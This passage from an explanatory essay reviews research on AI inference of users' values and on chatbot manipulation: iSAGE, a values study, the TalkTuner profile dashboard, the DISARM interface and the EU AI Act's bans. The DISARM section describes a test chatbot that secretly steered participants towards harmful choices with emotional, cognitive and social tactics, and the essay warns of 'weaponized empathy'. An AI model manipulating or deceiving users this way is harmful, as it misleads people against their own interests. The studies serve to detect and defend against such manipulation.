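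The danger is that the record describes who she used to be. If she hears that people like her oppose such projects, she may oppose this one to stay consistent, and her new letter then becomes part of the record. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could create self-fulfilling prophecies. They reply, in general terms, that iSAGE would track changes in a person's values, unlike an adviser that works from a fixed list. She could also reject its description, and deciding whether to do so would make her think about herself.

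The survey experiment with reversed answers gives some reason to doubt that this protection is enough, and a description based on years of emails would look far more convincing than a survey form.

The same record can also fit different motives. Giubilini and colleagues imagine a user named Alex who cares about her family but starts a job with long hours and frequent travel, so she visits her parents less often. iSAGE would suggest video calls and report that family has become less important to her relative to her career. But her calendar would look the same if she had taken the job to pay for her parents' care.

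Landes and colleagues classify iSAGE as an inspiration machine, though one of them, Cristina Voinea, helped propose the system. A statement such as "You would probably oppose this" is close to advice, and it may be harder to question than ordinary advice because it seems to come from the person's own life.

Giubilini and colleagues describe their contribution as theoretical only. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested something like iSAGE's central step. Twenty people chatted for about a month with a companion chatbot called Day, sending it 159 messages each on average. They then read four AI-written answers to each of several questions, without knowing how the AI had produced them, and rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6:

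| What the AI based the answer on | Wealth and responsibility | Community or individual freedom | Questions the participant wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's values questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| A random persona | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Values opposite to the participant's | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People clearly recognised themselves in the answers based on their own information. But a month of chats did little better than a questionnaire, and with only 20 people, the differences between the top two rows may be due to chance.

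The AI also filled in the values questionnaire on each person's behalf. Its answers matched the person's own moderately well, but it tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. An AI with this bias might tell the villager that she wants control over her own life when she actually wants the valley to stay as it was. Some errors came from what people happened to talk about. A participant who had told Day a lot about work pointed out that "my job is just a certain part of my life".

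By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues caution that a persuasive explanation can convince people even if it is inaccurate. They warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of a person to mislead them.

### A profile she can see and correct

iSAGE would describe a person when she asked it to, but an ordinary chatbot may adapt to its guesses about her without mentioning them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built TalkTuner, which displays some of those guesses. They didn't just ask the chatbot, because language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer. Instead they looked inside an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B:

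1. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of a known age, gender, education or social class.
2. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that recognises one of these attributes from the model's internal activity as it processes a conversation.
3. During a real conversation, the dashboard shows the probe's best guess about each attribute and how confident it is.
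4. If the user corrects a guess, the program shifts the model's internal activity to match the correction, and the model answers again.

The corrections changed the chatbot's answers. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct flights.

TalkTuner displays demographic guesses, not values or moral assumptions, so a version for the villager is hypothetical. She might ask how to object to the wind farm and get a reply that covers only price guarantees. The dashboard shows "Main concern: house price, 80%". She changes this to "wants a vote", and the new reply explains how to challenge the council's decision. She also learns that the first reply left this out because the system had assumed she was mainly concerned about her house price.

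Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, tried TalkTuner while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over the whole conversation, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

Participants rated their desire to see the profile 6.11 out of 7 on average, although several found it uncomfortable. One said of the hidden profile, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it." Nearly half used the controls to uncover biased answers. Even a wrong guess could be informative, as when a man who kept getting suggestions for dresses could see that the chatbot was treating him as a woman.

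The same display could give a guess false authority. The 80% is only a classifier's confidence, and the researchers trained TalkTuner's classifiers on imaginary people, but the villager might read it as a measurement and conclude that house prices are her real motive after all. One remedy is to show the evidence, as Yun and colleagues did by letting participants click on an inference to see the messages behind it. If the villager saw that the 80% was based on one question about house prices, she could judge how far to trust it.

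She might also delete a true guess because it is unflattering. That does little harm if the chatbot uses the profile only to help her, since she has said how she wants it to treat her. A visible profile is also less useful than the other two designs for testing a premise, because it can show her that the chatbot has inferred that she believes in consent without helping her decide whether she should.

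### Exposing manipulation as it happens

People will find it hard to examine their premises in a conversation designed to mislead them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (October 2026) tested an interface called DISARM that exposes manipulative tactics during the conversation. The 488 American participants each chose an everyday topic and exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot that secretly tried to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions.

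For 238 of them, DISARM interrupted after the chatbot's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, explained the tactic and showed the hidden aim it might serve. Participants could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

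| Average result | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's aim (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Rise in confidence in one's own rating (0–100 scale) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| "It had good intentions" (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| "Its advice was biased" (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

The shift was 78% smaller with DISARM, but most participants still didn't confront the chatbot. Of the 1,927 messages they sent with the interface, 40.5% showed no resistance, 28.4% disputed what the chatbot had said, and only 4.6% challenged its motives. People who went along with the chatbot more often tended to move further towards its aim, but they may already have been easier to persuade.

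This is the strongest evidence so far that an interface can protect people during a conversation, but DISARM relied on information that a dishonest developer would not supply. The chatbot recorded its tactic and hidden aim before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that record. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled 100 replies (kappa 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance would predict (0.01 to 0.11).

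The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell whether participants resisted the manipulation itself or stopped trusting a chatbot that the interface had labelled manipulative. If they had stopped trusting the chatbot, a false warning could make people ignore good advice. Everyone with DISARM saw all its features, so the opening notice alone may have produced most of the effect.

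A smaller shift doesn't show that the chatbot helped the villager examine her belief, since she could keep it by ignoring everything the chatbot said. If she changed her mind after a fair question, a test that measures only shifts would count that as a failure.

### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) bans some manipulation outright. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if all of these conditions hold:

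- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm condition excludes a lot. A chatbot that deceives people into ruinous investments could well meet it, but a developer's chatbot that misleads the villager into withdrawing her letter might not, unless losing her chance to object counts as significant harm. The Act's preamble adds that a company need not have intended the harm, which matters for chatbots that learn to manipulate people in training without anyone planning it. Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with a similar harm condition.

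The same article bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. So an employer may not use software that infers a call-centre worker's emotions from her voice, as some of the measures tested by Krzemińska and colleagues would. But the ban would not apply if the employer used a language model to judge whether she was angry from only the words in her emails, though data protection and employment law might. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban differently.

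The emotion ban could also affect Lara's assistant, which would monitor users' bodies and mental states and warn them when they were in no condition to decide. A school could not offer a version that inferred anger from a pupil's pulse, unless the school had a medical or safety reason. A version that detected only fatigue would probably be allowed, because the Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion.

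The emotion ban does not cover a private chatbot that infers the villager's feelings or values from her messages at home. Article 5 also bans some systems that deduce political opinions or religious beliefs, but again only if they use biometric data. The ban on manipulation still applies to private chatbots.

These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2026, the Act has also required chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. It does not require them to show users any inferences made about them. EU data protection law gives people the right to see and correct the personal data that organisations hold on them. That probably covers an inferred profile, but the villager would have to suspect that one exists before asking for it.
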